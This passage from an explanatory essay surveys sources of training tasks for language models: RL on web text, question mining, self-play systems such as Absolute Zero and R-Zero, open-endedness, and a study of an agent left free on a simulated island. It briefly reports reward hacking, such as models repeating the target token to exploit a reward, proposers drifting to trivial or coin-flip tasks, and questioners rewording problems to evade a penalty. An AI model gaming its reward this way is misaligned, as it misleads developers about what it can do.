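Commercial demand is only partly a rival explanation, because developers respond to it by buying environments. Logic puzzles help separate the effect of demand from that of environments, since they have exact graders but little commercial value. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, models solved a substantial share of the grid puzzles only if they had been trained on them, so an exact grader helped only when someone used it in training.

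The role of computing power is harder to determine from published results. On the Remote Labor Index, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored about twice as high as the company's Opus 5.5. If Anthropic trained both on similar environments, that would suggest that model size or the amount of computing power explains the gap.

Developers could test this by adapting the grid of recipes and texts to reinforcement learning. They would train copies of one base model on environments from 2024 and from 2026, using several amounts of computing power for each, and test every copy on both exactly graded work and work that experts judge. A large gain from the newer environments with the same computing power would be strong evidence for the environment bottleneck. If scores depended almost entirely on computing power, better environments would matter less than even Greenblatt thinks, since he expects them to drive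 a substantial part of normal progress. To find out whether grading causes the unevenness, developers could add reliably graded environments for one kind of office work but not for a similar kind. If only the first improved, that would favour the grading explanation over better perception or general ability, which should help both.

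## What would one environment for everything need, and can text provide it?

An environment for everything would be a single source of tasks and feedback, broad enough that developers could stop building separate environments. The problems described so far imply five requirements.

- Broad coverage: skills often fail to carry over between unlike environments, so the source would have to include most kinds of work itself.
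- Trustworthy feedback: training reinforces whatever earns a high score, including tricks that the grader misses.
- Tasks at the right difficulty: a model learns nothing from a task it always or never solves, and the useful range moves as the model improves.
- Relevance to work people value: the tasks have to exercise skills that somebody wants.
- Affordable scale: at $200 to $2,000 per task, nobody can buy hundreds of millions of them.

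One environment for everything would have to meet all of these requirements. Self-play at Go provides exact feedback, evenly matched opponents and cheap games, but AlphaGo Zero learned only Go. A panel of experts from every profession, setting and marking tasks all day, would meet the first four requirements but be unaffordable.

Kevin Lu, an AI researcher, argues in his essay *The Only Important Technology Is the Internet* (2025) that the internet met requirements like these for next-token prediction. Web text is extremely diverse and ranges from simple explanations to research papers. People wrote it for their own purposes, so it reflects what they care about, and AI developers did not have to commission it. It also provides its own feedback, since every text contains the next token to be predicted. Lu therefore credits the success of language models more to the internet than to advances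 in model design, and argues that reinforcement learning has no equivalent source yet.

People had used the web for decades before anyone knew how well it would suit pretraining, so a source for reinforcement learning might also exist already. The two candidates below are the set of all possible environments and the web itself.

### Every possible environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence in 2007 that covers every environment a computer could simulate. An agent's universal intelligence is

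Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning a rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment. The sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates μ.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of that environment. One with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million.

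Legg and Hutter wanted a general definition of intelligence, so it makes sense that their formula includes everything. But the formula has three problems as a source of training tasks.

The first problem is that no program can compute K(μ). Finding it would require running every shorter program and checking whether that program simulates μ. Some of those programs never stop, and no general method can identify all of them. A developer could avoid this problem by sampling short programs at random, but the other two would remain.

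K also depends on the reference machine, the computer whose programs are being measured. A translator can convert programs for one machine into programs for another, so changing machines alters K by at most the length of the translator. But even a 100-bit translator allows an environment's weight to change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Someone could design a machine that simulates a payroll office when given a certain one-bit program, which would give the office a weight of one half. But the designer would then have chosen the useful work and hidden that choice in the machine.

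On an ordinary machine, the weighting does not favour human work, so an agent could fail at every human job and lose almost none of its score. The rules of a payroll office depend on tax law, contracts and local habits, so even the shortest program for the office would be long. If that program took a million bits, the office's weight would be 2^(−1,000,000). Vastly more environments with arbitrary, meaningless rules would have shortest programs of the same length, and each would have the same weight as the office.

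Cowsik and colleagues, whose self-play method for pretraining appears earlier, tested something close to this weighting. They drew 164 million programs at random, favouring short ones. Some printed arithmetic sequences such as 1, 3, 5, 7, but none printed the Fibonacci numbers or a geometric, quadratic or cubic sequence. The generator that adapted to its learner found all of these within 512 rounds. The models had fewer than 25 million parameters, but model size does not affect the odds of drawing such programs at random.

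Adaptive search helps with difficulty, but it cannot supply facts about the world. A model has to get those directly from the world or from a record of it, and human text is the largest such record.

### Reasoning before the next token

Morris (2025), in *How to scale RL to 10^26 FLOPs*, proposes using web text for reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. He was working on reinforcement learning at Meta and thought that building many separate environments was messy, because nobody knew which skills to train or how to combine them. He argues mainly that next-token prediction can already be graded, because checking whether a model has predicted the next words of a web page is no different in principle from checking its answer to a mathematics problem. He thinks developers concentrated on mathematics and code because answers there are easy to check, but that models should be able to learn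 to reason from any kind of text.

The method has four steps.

1. The trainer takes a passage and hides everything after a certain point.
2. The model writes several separate chains of reasoning about what comes next and makes a prediction after each one.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real continuation.
4. An update makes the reasoning that led to better predictions more likely.

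Nobody has to write a task, a grader or an example of good reasoning. Morris left several details open, including how to score a prediction and how often the model should stop to reason. He also pointed out that some tokens are too easy to need reasoning, while others are impossible to guess however long the model thinks.

A month earlier, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had tested a simple version in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*. They started from a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, and trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. A smaller model picked out the tokens that were hard to predict. At each of these positions, the larger model made eight attempts to predict the text that came next. An attempt scored 1 if the predicted text exactly matched the start of the real continuation, and 0 otherwise.

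The trained model predicted 23.8% of the hardest tokens correctly, compared with 20.4% for the original model when it predicted them directly. When the original model had to reason first, it got only 1.4% right, which suggests that much of the training probably went into learning an unfamiliar exercise. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the score rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

Dong and colleagues compared their method with ordinary next-token training on the same text, but not with ordinary training that used the same computing power. The next-token training cut the model's score on a set of reasoning questions from 51.2% to 10.7%. The written solutions are much shorter than the model's usual reasoning, so training on them may simply have stopped it from producing long reasoning, which makes this a weak baseline. Morris objects that the experiment was fine-tuning on a small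 mathematics dataset and should not be called pretraining, though he thinks the idea is worth pursuing.

Exact matching also penalizes reasonable predictions. In one example from Dong and colleagues, the text breaks off after "we can go over some", and the model's candidates include "examples", "steps" and "methods". All three make sense, but only the word the author used earns a reward. Selecting tokens that are hard to predict doesn't solve this, because some require reasoning, such as the total at the end of a calculation, but others are arbitrary, such as the winning number in a raffle.

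### The test at equal computing power

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replaced the all-or-nothing score with

r = log p(x | context, thought) − log p̄(x | context)

Here x is the true next token, p is the probability the model gives it after reasoning, and p̄ is the probability a slowly updated copy of the model gives it without reasoning. If a chain of reasoning raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is log(2.5), or about 0.92. If it lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is −0.69. Reasoning can therefore receive a positive reward for making "examples" more likely even if "steps" remains the model's first choice. Dong and colleagues had avoided this kind of reward because, they report, models tend to exploit it by repeating the target token in their reasoning.

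Hatamizadeh and colleagues ran the comparison that Dong and colleagues did not run. They trained copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on a collection of reasoning-style text and averaged their scores on mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Further training | Text used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.2 |
| Ordinary, same text | 170 million tokens | 35.0 |
| Ordinary, same computing power | 6 billion tokens | 38.0 |
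| RLP | 170 million tokens | 43.4 |

With equal computing power, RLP beat ordinary training by 5.3 points while using about a thirty-fifth of the text, the strongest result for the approach so far. It also worked on text from web pages, scoring 42.1, which supports Morris's view that reasoning practice need not come from mathematics and code. But that text consisted of questions and answers taken from the pages, and the comparison at equal computing power covered only the reasoning-style collection.

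The advantage also shrank when the models went through the usual later training. In a separate experiment with a billion tokens of general text, RLP led ordinary training on the same text by 5.2 points. After both models had imitated worked solutions and then practised on mathematics with an automatic grader, the lead was 2.6 points. A 12-billion-parameter model's lead over its conventionally trained counterpart fell from 18.5 points to 2.8. A lead of two or three points is still useful, but these figures suggest that RLP mostly provides early what later training would have provided anyway, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the gains as compounding.

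The method takes far too much computation to apply to every token. To learn from a single token of text, Hatamizadeh and colleagues had the model write 16 chains of reasoning of up to 2,048 tokens each, or up to 32,768 tokens in total. When they limited the reasoning to 64 tokens, the average score fell to 11.5, far below that of the untrained model. They therefore picked one random token per document. Applying the method to all 5.9 trillion of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens could take about 190 quadrillion generated tokens. For now, this kind of training is an extra stage for a model that has already had ordinary pretraining on text.

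*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes a variant in which the model predicts the next segment of text instead of one token. The grade depends less on a single word choice, but the grader has to decide whether two differently worded segments mean the same thing.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, go further and train on text and tasks together, using one loss. This resembles the shared formula in *DeepSeekMath* described earlier, but an incorrect attempt at a task has a weight of 0 instead of a negative weight, and a correct attempt has a weight of 1/p̂, where p̂ is the share of attempts that succeeded. If two of eight attempts are correct, the tokens in each of those two get a weight of 4. In experiments with a 124-million-parameter model, mixing the sources gave better results on reasoning puzzles than training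 in separate stages with the same total computing power. But people had still designed those puzzles to have checkable answers. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026), which also brings reinforcement learning closer to pretraining, relies on reasoning tasks with automatic graders too. A shared training method makes it easier to combine text with tasks, but developers still need a source of tasks.

### Mining web pages for questions

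Another way to get tasks from text is to turn each document into questions with known answers. *Webscale-RL* (Cen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this in four stages.

1. A language model discards pages that are mostly menus and other boilerplate, or that make no sense on their own.
2. It assigns each remaining page a subject and up to three kinds of reader. For an article about health, these might be a doctor, a patient and a journalist.
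3. It writes questions that each reader might ask. Every question has to make sense without the page and have a short answer, such as a number, a date or a name.
4. It checks that the page supports the answer and that the question does not give the answer away.

From about a million documents, Cen and colleagues generated 1.2 million questions, including some on subjects such as commerce and lifestyle that most reinforcement learning datasets leave out. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on 150,000 of the questions. It averaged 52.1% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.3% for a copy that continued ordinary pretraining on the source documents. More than half of that gap came from one mathematics benchmark, MATH500, where the scores were 58.0% and 44.0%. The two models scored almost the same on the two coding benchmarks.

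Cen and colleagues report that their method can match continued pretraining with up to 100 times fewer tokens. That figure counts only the documents behind the questions. It leaves out the tokens the model generated in its attempts and the computation used by the language models that wrote the questions and graded the answers, so it does not show that the method uses less computing power.

A mined question is also a poor way to teach a fact. If a page states the year a company moved its headquarters and the model doesn't know it, every attempt will probably fail, and the score of 0 won't reveal the right year. Ordinary training on the page would show the model the year directly. Mined questions are more useful where the model already knows the relevant facts and has to reason from them, which may be why the largest gain was in mathematics.

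Requiring a short answer rules out proofs, explanations and most professional writing. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by using multiple choice. In one example, a textbook explains what happens when ammonia is added to copper sulfate. GPT-5 hides the equation for the reaction between ammonia and water, then writes several false equations that look similar. The model being trained has to pick the real one. Most of the 700,000 tasks came from material without an automatic grader, including proofs from a mathematics forum, university textbooks and programming problems with no tests.

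They tested the tasks on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving. Only about a quarter of its 136,000 existing tasks still produced both successes and failures. After another 1,100 hours of processor time, the model's science score rose 3.5 points with the new tasks included, compared with 0.1 points with the old tasks alone. Its mathematics score rose 2.7 points compared with 0.6, and its coding score rose 2.1 compared with 1.0. With a similar amount of computing power, training on the hand-written problem generators from Zeng and colleagues helped a lot in mathematics but raised the science score by only 0.6 points. Text seems to be the better source for subjects that depend on knowledge, because it is hard to write a program that generates problems in medicine or economics.

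Multiple-choice answers are trivial to grade, but a model can get them right by guessing. Lu and colleagues count a task as useful if 16 attempts include both successes and failures, and about 70% of their tasks met that standard. But with nine options, a model that guessed at random would get at least one of 16 attempts right about 85% of the time, so a mixed result does not show that a task requires reasoning. The improvement on benchmarks that mostly do not use multiple choice is better evidence that the model learned something more general.

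The same method produced 180,000 cybersecurity tasks, mainly from web pages. Training on them raised a four-billion-parameter model's average on three security benchmarks from 74.6% to 79.0%. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, a multiple-choice test about security threats. The other two scores rose by 2.3 and 0.7 points. Even so, a developer who wanted to train a model in a new specialty got a usable set of tasks without hiring anyone to write them.

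*ARES* (2026) extends question mining to longer answers. For each document, it generates a question, a reference answer and a rubric with weighted criteria. This covers more kinds of work than multiple choice, but it has the difficulties with rubrics and judging models described earlier.

### How well text meets the requirements

Text does best on coverage. It includes subjects for which nobody has built an environment, and a developer can turn text on a new subject into tasks within days. Much of it also concerns work people value, although it covers published knowledge far better than one company's internal procedures.

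The feedback is exact, but it measures agreement with the author. If a page gives the wrong dose of a medicine, next-token training rewards the model for predicting the wrong dose. Question mining has the same weakness, because its checker only tests whether the page supports the answer. Cross-checking several pages would catch some errors, but not those that many pages repeat.

Developers can adjust the difficulty automatically by choosing which tokens to hide or how many false options to include, although the raffle problem shows that uncertainty alone is a poor guide. This approach nearly eliminates the cost of writing tasks but steeply raises the cost of computing power. Good text is also limited, but a developer using thousands of reasoning tokens for each hidden one would use up its budget long before it ran out of web text.

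Text therefore removes the work of building tasks one by one, but it keeps the dependence on human writing.

The most serious shortcoming is that predicting a record of someone's actions differs from acting. Suppose an engineer publishes a log of a server repair, with 20 commands and the server's response to each. A model that predicts the log is always shown the response to the engineer's command, even if it would have typed something else. If the model agrees with the engineer 90% of the time at each step, its chance of agreeing at all 20 is 12% (0.9²⁰), so 88% of the time it would issue at least one command whose result the log does not contain. Cen and colleagues similarly criticize pretraining for never exposing a model to the consequences of its own output. Their questions let the model produce its own answers, but each question ends after one answer, and nothing in the world changes.

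Records can also mislead a model about what its actions would cause. Hospital notes may show that patients who receive a certain drug die more often, because doctors give it to the sickest. A model could predict those deaths accurately and still be wrong about whether giving the drug would help. More notes would improve the prediction but would not correct the mistake unless they recorded how sick each patient was or described a trial that assigned the drug at random.

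Some text explains the consequences of actions. Medical papers report trials, and manuals describe what commands do, so a model can have a good idea of how to repair a server before it has ever used one. But no manual covers every combination of software, settings and earlier mistakes. The model has to run its command on a particular server, or on something that behaves like it, to find out what the command does there.

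## Can a model set and grade its own tasks?

Unlike a written record, an opponent can respond to what a model does. In self-play, copies of a model supply each other's opponents or tasks, so nobody has to write the next exercise. AlphaGo Zero mastered Go this way, which raises the question of whether language models could improve the same way.

### What Go provides

Educating Silicon's *Where is the world rich in feedback?* lists several reasons why Go and chess suit self-play. The game is its own perfect simulator, and a computer can play it with little computation. Most games have a winner, so the result shows which player is better. Opponents of equal strength keep the difficulty right. Games are also fairly short, at about 200 moves in Go and 40 in chess, and a player has roughly 250 possible moves each turn in Go and 35 in chess.

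Language tasks have some of these features:

| Feature | Formal proofs | Programs | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Yes | Yes, for what a program does | No |
| Clear result | A proof is valid or it isn't | Tests pass or they don't | Readers disagree |
| Matching difficulty | Somebody has to choose a suitable theorem | Somebody has to choose a suitable problem | Two writers can compete, if someone can judge them |
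| Cheap trials | Usually | Usually | Cheap to write, expensive to judge |

When a model plays against a well-matched opponent, almost every game is informative. The main thing proofs and programs lack is such an opponent. If a proof checker rejects every attempt, its output doesn't show which attempt came closest.

A second copy of the model could set problems at the right level of difficulty, but it needs an incentive to do so. In remarks quoted by the investment firm Amplify Partners, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher known for systems that play poker and Diplomacy, describes two rewards that would fail. If the problem setter is rewarded whenever the solver fails, it will set impossible problems. If it is rewarded most when the solver succeeds half the time, it can just ask the solver to guess the result of a coin flip.

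### Absolute Zero, step by step

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) largely avoids both problems by restricting the tasks to short Python programs. One model acts as both proposer and solver.

1. The proposer looks at a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different program, together with an input.
2. Python runs the program. It rejects any program that crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise, it records the output.
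3. The solver sees part of the task and has to work out the rest. It may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples.
4. Python checks the answer.
5. An update to the weights reinforces good proposals and correct solutions.

If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise.

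A task gets a reward of zero if the solver succeeds in all or none of its attempts. Otherwise, the reward is the fraction of attempts that fail, so a task solved in two of eight attempts gets 0.75 and one solved in six gets 0.25. If the solver's true success rate is p, the expected reward over eight attempts is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 26%.

In one task, the proposer wrote a program that keeps a running total of a list, looks for two totals that differ by a target number, and returns the earlier one. The solver had to find an input that makes the program return 1. It tried the list 1, 2 with a target of 1, traced the steps and saw that this failed. After several more tries, it reached the list 2, −1, 1. The running totals are 2, 1 and 2, the last two differ by 1, and the program returns 1. The proposer had used a different input, but any input that gives the right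 output counts.

Training on such tasks raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model from 40.2 to 50.4. Its coding score rose by 5.0 points and its mathematics score by 15.2, although it had practised no ordinary mathematics problems. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion.

Absolute Zero's score of 50.4 beat the 48.6 of the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 problems selected by people. But that model started from the general version of the same base model, while Absolute Zero started from the coding version. When Absolute Zero started from the general version, it scored 46.8. Its lead therefore depends partly on a base model that had already been trained on more code.

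Learning to propose tasks contributed less to the improvement than task variety did. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the general model still scored 45.4, keeping 5.6 of its 7.0 points of improvement. The score fell to 43.8 when the proposer could not see its earlier tasks, and to 43.3 when the solver only predicted outputs.

"Zero data" refers to the practice tasks. The method still needs a programming language and a model pretrained on human text and code. The researchers also chose the three kinds of task and wrote the prompts, the rewards and the list of forbidden packages. They supplied one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and report that the model could have started without it.

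Python guarantees that each task has a right answer, but not that the task is worth solving. Suppose the proposer asks whether the result of a long, pointless calculation is odd or even. A solver that cannot do the calculation will guess right about half the time, as with Brown's coin flip, so the proposer earns a reward of about 0.5.

### Who supplies the right answer?

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou et al., 2026) classifies self-play methods by how many agents take part and how they interact. Where a method gets its right answers is a better guide to when it will stop working.

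SPIRAL, described earlier, scores its poker and noughts-and-crosses games by their rules. The feedback is therefore exact, but the model practises only the skills those games use.

*SPICE* (2025) takes its answers from documents. One copy of the model reads a document and writes a question about it, and another copy tries to answer without seeing the document. This raised scores by about nine points in both mathematics and general reasoning. The method resembles the question mining in the previous section, except that the questioner learns to write questions at the solver's level. It also inherits any errors in the documents, as question mining does.

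*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2026) extends Absolute Zero's approach to real software projects by training one model both to insert bugs and to repair them, with tests defining each bug. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 10.4 points, and it consistently scored higher than a version trained on human-written bug reports. It still needed human-written projects to insert the bugs into.

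*R-Zero* (2025) removes the outside source. A questioner writes mathematics problems, a solver attempts each one several times, and the most common answer counts as correct. The questioner's reward is highest when half of the solver's answers agree with that majority. This reward can lead to a version of the coin-flip problem. Suppose the questioner asks for the area of a triangle but gives only two sides, 5 and 7. The answer depends on the angle between them. The solver might assume a right angle in half of its attempts and answer 17.5. The questioner then gets the highest reward for a question with no right answer, and the solver learns to assume right angles.

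### How R-Zero fails

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, found that this happens on a large scale. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with R-Zero and had a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, check samples of the questions. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth.

R-Zero's filter then lowered the share of valid questions. It keeps questions on which the solver's answers partly agree, and ambiguous questions tend to produce partial agreement. Only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions were valid after filtering, so an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass the filter as a valid one.

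The questions also became repetitive. R-Zero penalizes questions with similar wording, but the questioner could avoid the penalty by rewording a problem or changing its numbers. In the fifth round, three types of problem made up 59.5% of the sample. The wording measure split the largest type into 22 groups.

The model's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell to 34.6 by the tenth. By then, the majority answer was right for only about 2% of the valid questions, so the solver was training almost entirely on wrong answers. *AERO* (2026) reports a similar but milder decline in another system, where the accuracy of majority answers fell to 35% by the fifth round as the questions became harder.

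To test whether invalid questions harm training, Li and colleagues trained one model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set with those 507 repaired. The model trained on the repaired set scored 49.9, and the other scored 46.5. GPT-5.6 Sol made the repairs, so some of its knowledge may have entered the repaired set, although the repairs were meant to keep the difficulty the same.

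The replacement, R-Quest, first teaches the solver to reject invalid questions. A copy of the base model also compares each new question with eight others to catch disguised repeats. R-Quest avoided the collapse and scored 51.9 after ten rounds. Most of that improvement came in the first five rounds, when its best score was 51.6. The method needs an outside check at the start, because GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the examples that taught the solver which questions were invalid.

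### A judge that improves with the model

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon et al., 2026) extends self-play to open-ended requests, such as for advice or business writing, which have no right answer to vote on. A challenger writes tasks, a solver responds, and a judging model scores the responses. If the judge never changes, the solver eventually improves until the judge can no longer tell good answers from better ones. J-Zero therefore keeps training the judge, using pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the models produced it.

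- The solver's answer should beat the challenger's, because only the solver trains to answer well.
- An answer assembled from solved subtasks should beat one that the solver writes in a single attempt.

An independent model, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the first rule about 88% of the time at the start and 66% later. It agreed with the second rule only 21% of the time in the first round, when the solver was too weak to benefit from splitting up a task, but 70% to 80% of the time in later rounds. Many of the early labels were therefore wrong, although the two rules partly compensated for each other's errors.

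J-Zero was still improving after ten rounds. Using the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model as Li and colleagues, it gained 9.5 points on tasks with checkable answers and 11.2 on open-ended ones. Training with a fixed judge produced 82% of the gain on checkable tasks and 60% of the gain on open-ended ones, but stopped helping after about three rounds. The fixed judge was an existing reward model, which means that much of what the solver learned was already encoded in that model.

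| Method | Source of tasks | Source of right answers | Gain | Where gains stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | The model | Python | 10.2 points (7B coding model) | Smallest model levels off; larger ones still improving after 200 steps |
| SPIRAL | Game opponents | Rules of the games | 10.5 points (4B base model) | Only 1.4 to 2.0 points for models with earlier training |
| R-Zero | The model | Majority vote | 2.9 points | Round three, followed by collapse |
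| R-Quest | The model | Majority vote after a validity check | 5.8 points | Nearly flat after round five |
| J-Zero | The model | A reward model that keeps training | 9.5 points, or 11.2 on open-ended tasks | Still rising at round ten |

The gains were measured on different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Even the longest of these runs is short compared with AlphaGo Zero's training, which took millions of games.

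### Can a closed loop keep teaching?

A model that sets its own tasks can stop improving even when its grader is reliable. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that self-play stalls when it produces more data without more learnable structure. They note that Absolute Zero's proposer tends to drift towards trivial programs that return their input. They also note that *Dr. Zero* (2026), in which a model writes and answers its own questions, peaked early and then declined, even though the model could look up outside facts with a search engine.

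Liu and colleagues argue that a proposer and solver can learn from each other even though they start from the same weights, because some problems, like the inserted bugs described earlier, are much easier to create than to solve. A model can also multiply two large prime numbers and ask for the factors, and practice at finding them can teach a real skill.

They measure what is left to learn by looking for the model P that gives the shortest total description of the data X:

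|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the model, which represents the structure it has found. The second is the information needed to specify what the model still cannot predict. Repeated copies of one exercise make both terms small, while random digits make only the second large. Useful training data has a large first term, but how large depends on the learner, because a small model may find no pattern in data that a larger one could compress. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend making the model larger, or letting it reason for longer, as training goes on. They also recommend letting it look for new information outside the loop.

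Results from other fields support the second recommendation, though not uniformly. *RemoteZero* (2026) trains models to answer questions about satellite images. Performance levelled off after six rounds on a fixed set of queries, but kept improving when the researchers repeatedly doubled the number of queries. By contrast, *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models that process images, used no outside data and was still improving in its fifth round. R-Zero had begun to decline by then, so stalling is not inevitable that early.

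### Generating whole environments

In all of these methods, the model writes new tasks under fixed rules. Earlier research also tried to generate the environments.

*POET* (2019), developed at Uber, trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses. A few numbers, such as stump height and gap width, describe each course. The system changes those numbers to make new courses, and keeps a course if it differs from earlier ones and is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. Each course has its own walker, but the system regularly tries walkers on one another's courses and replaces a course's walker when another does better. Some walkers learned to cross courses that direct training could not solve, because skills from an unrelated course turned out to be useful. But POET can only vary the features its designers listed, so it cannot produce new kinds of obstacles.

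In DeepMind's XLand (2021), a program builds three-dimensional worlds and combines simple conditions into goals, such as holding a certain object while staying out of an opponent's sight. DeepMind trained agents on about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, selecting games that suited each agent's current ability. The agents could then play some games they had never seen, including a form of hide-and-seek. People still chose the objects and the conditions that the program could combine into goals.

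In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model writes each new environment as a program, including the code that rewards success, instead of relying on a fixed list. A language model then compares the environment with similar earlier ones and decides whether it is different in an interesting way. If an agent learns the task, the program goes into an archive that is used as inspiration for later ones. In principle, this method can generate anything a program can simulate. The language model's judgement of what is interesting comes from the human writing it was pretrained on.

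*PAIRED* (2020) addresses Brown's problem of impossible tasks without any such judgement. It trains two students on each environment and rewards the environment designer with the second student's score minus the first's. In an impossible maze, both students score zero, so the reward is zero. The reward for a coin-flip task also averages zero, because neither student can guess better than the other. A positive difference shows that a task is possible and that the first student could improve, but not whether the skill is useful.

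### New and learnable for whom?

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness, the goal of these systems. A system is open-ended if an observer finds what it produces both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting the item produced at time T, after seeing everything up to time t.

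- Novelty: for any fixed t, later items eventually become harder to predict. For every T after t, there is a later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: seeing more items makes the next ones easier to predict. If t < t′ < T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

A system fails the first condition if it repeats itself and the second if it prints random digits. R-Zero nearly fails both, because its questions became repetitive and many had no answer to learn.

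Whether a series of tasks is novel and learnable depends on the observer. Chess problems that gradually introduce new tactics are both for a beginner. But a grandmaster already knows the tactics, and someone who doesn't know how the pieces move can't learn the tactics from the problems.

If the observer is a person, a system stops being open-ended once its products are too advanced for people to learn from, even if a model still could. If the observer is the model in training, open-endedness depends on what that model can learn, but old tasks count as novel again if the model forgets them. If the observer is a simple program, it can wrongly count the system's tasks as new. R-Zero's measure of wording, for example, counted one type of problem as 22 new ones.

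### An agent with nothing to do

In October 2026, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT reported in *Is this machine playing?* what a language model does when nobody gives it a task. They put Claude Opus 4.7 in control of a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The model received text descriptions of its surroundings and could walk, jump, and pick up, place and throw objects. Thirteen copies ran separately for 30 hours each. Every hour, the software reset the island and cleared the conversation, but each copy kept its notes.

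The agents built towers, climbed hills, bowled with the rock and tried to juggle. They also ran experiments, and several found that throwing the rock hard enough produces extra cubes, a feature the researchers had hidden for them to discover. Six found that a block thrown in mid-jump goes much higher because it keeps the speed of the jump. The researchers had not known that their simulator allowed this.

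To measure learning, the team gave these agents four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 agents that had no experience of the island. The experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the highest peak, compared with 3.5 for the others, but they did not build taller towers. The weights never changed, so anything the agents had learned had to be in their notes. When the team deleted every mention of the cube-making trick from one agent's notes, the average number of five-block towers it built fell from six to two.

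The notes also preserved mistakes. One agent recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing, told itself not to waste time on it, and never got onto a raised platform. Another wrote that it should throw blocks into place instead of stacking them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted that belief. Both agents would have discovered their mistakes if they had tested these beliefs again in the simulator, but nothing prompted them to.

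The agents' activity did not grow steadily more complex over thirty hours of freedom. The agent that never climbed drew a different figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours, including a butterfly and a sailboat. Another agent spent most of the second half of its run laying out patterns and constellations. Whether this counts as novelty again depends on the observer. The researchers classify most of these figures as a single activity, drawing, but someone interested in the shapes would see a new one every hour.

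The study also did not compare free exploration with assigned practice. An agent told to spend 30 hours on towers might have learned more about towers, or might never have discovered the mid-jump throw.

Wright (2026) reports in *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* that the team wanted as few constraints as possible, but its instructions in the main runs described the agent as curious and easily bored. The team removed that description in five further runs and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. The model mattered more, since agents based on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 did far fewer kinds of things.

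### Does self-play need people?

The island agents' ideas of what to do were plainly human. Bowling, mandalas and the constellation Orion all come from the text the model learned from. This supports the second part of a common objection, that a model setting its own tasks needs either an outside check on its answers or a human sense of what is interesting.

Strong evidence supports the need for an outside check. R-Zero, which had none, ended up below its starting point. The methods that lasted longer used Python, the rules of a game, labels from a stronger model or an existing reward model as the check. A person does not have to do the checking each time, but somebody has to provide a check that the model cannot override. The island's physics could serve as one without any scoring rule, but only when an agent chose to run the test.

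A human sense of what is interesting seems less necessary for finding learnable patterns. The self-play pretraining by Cowsik and colleagues, described earlier, rewarded only learning progress and still found varied number sequences. Absolute Zero's proposer likewise needed only a crude measure of difficulty.

Human interests matter more for finding tasks that are useful to people. A reward for learning progress gives a system no reason to practise payroll before an equally learnable game with arbitrary rules. Developers can supply a preference for useful tasks by choosing the documents in SPICE, the software projects in software self-play or the games in SPIRAL. They can also leave the choice to a language model that has learned this preference from text, as in OMNI-EPIC. Either way, a payroll task also needs an environment that behaves like a payroll office, and Python can provide one only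 if a person or a model has first written its rules.

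## Can a learned simulator replace separately built environments?

A learned simulator, also called a world model, is a model trained to predict how an environment would respond to an agent's actions. In a simulated payroll office, it takes what has happened so far and the agent's latest action, such as submitting a timesheet, and generates a response, such as a payslip or an error message. The agent then continues as if the payroll software had responded. If a model could learn the rules of a payroll office from its records, nobody would need to write them out.

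One network could in principle replace thousands of programs, since switching from payroll software to email would only take a different prompt. It could also respond within seconds where the real environment is slow. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) argues that the time and resources needed for interaction are now the main obstacle to better agents. In machine learning work, a single action such as training a model can take days, and checking a scientific result can take months.

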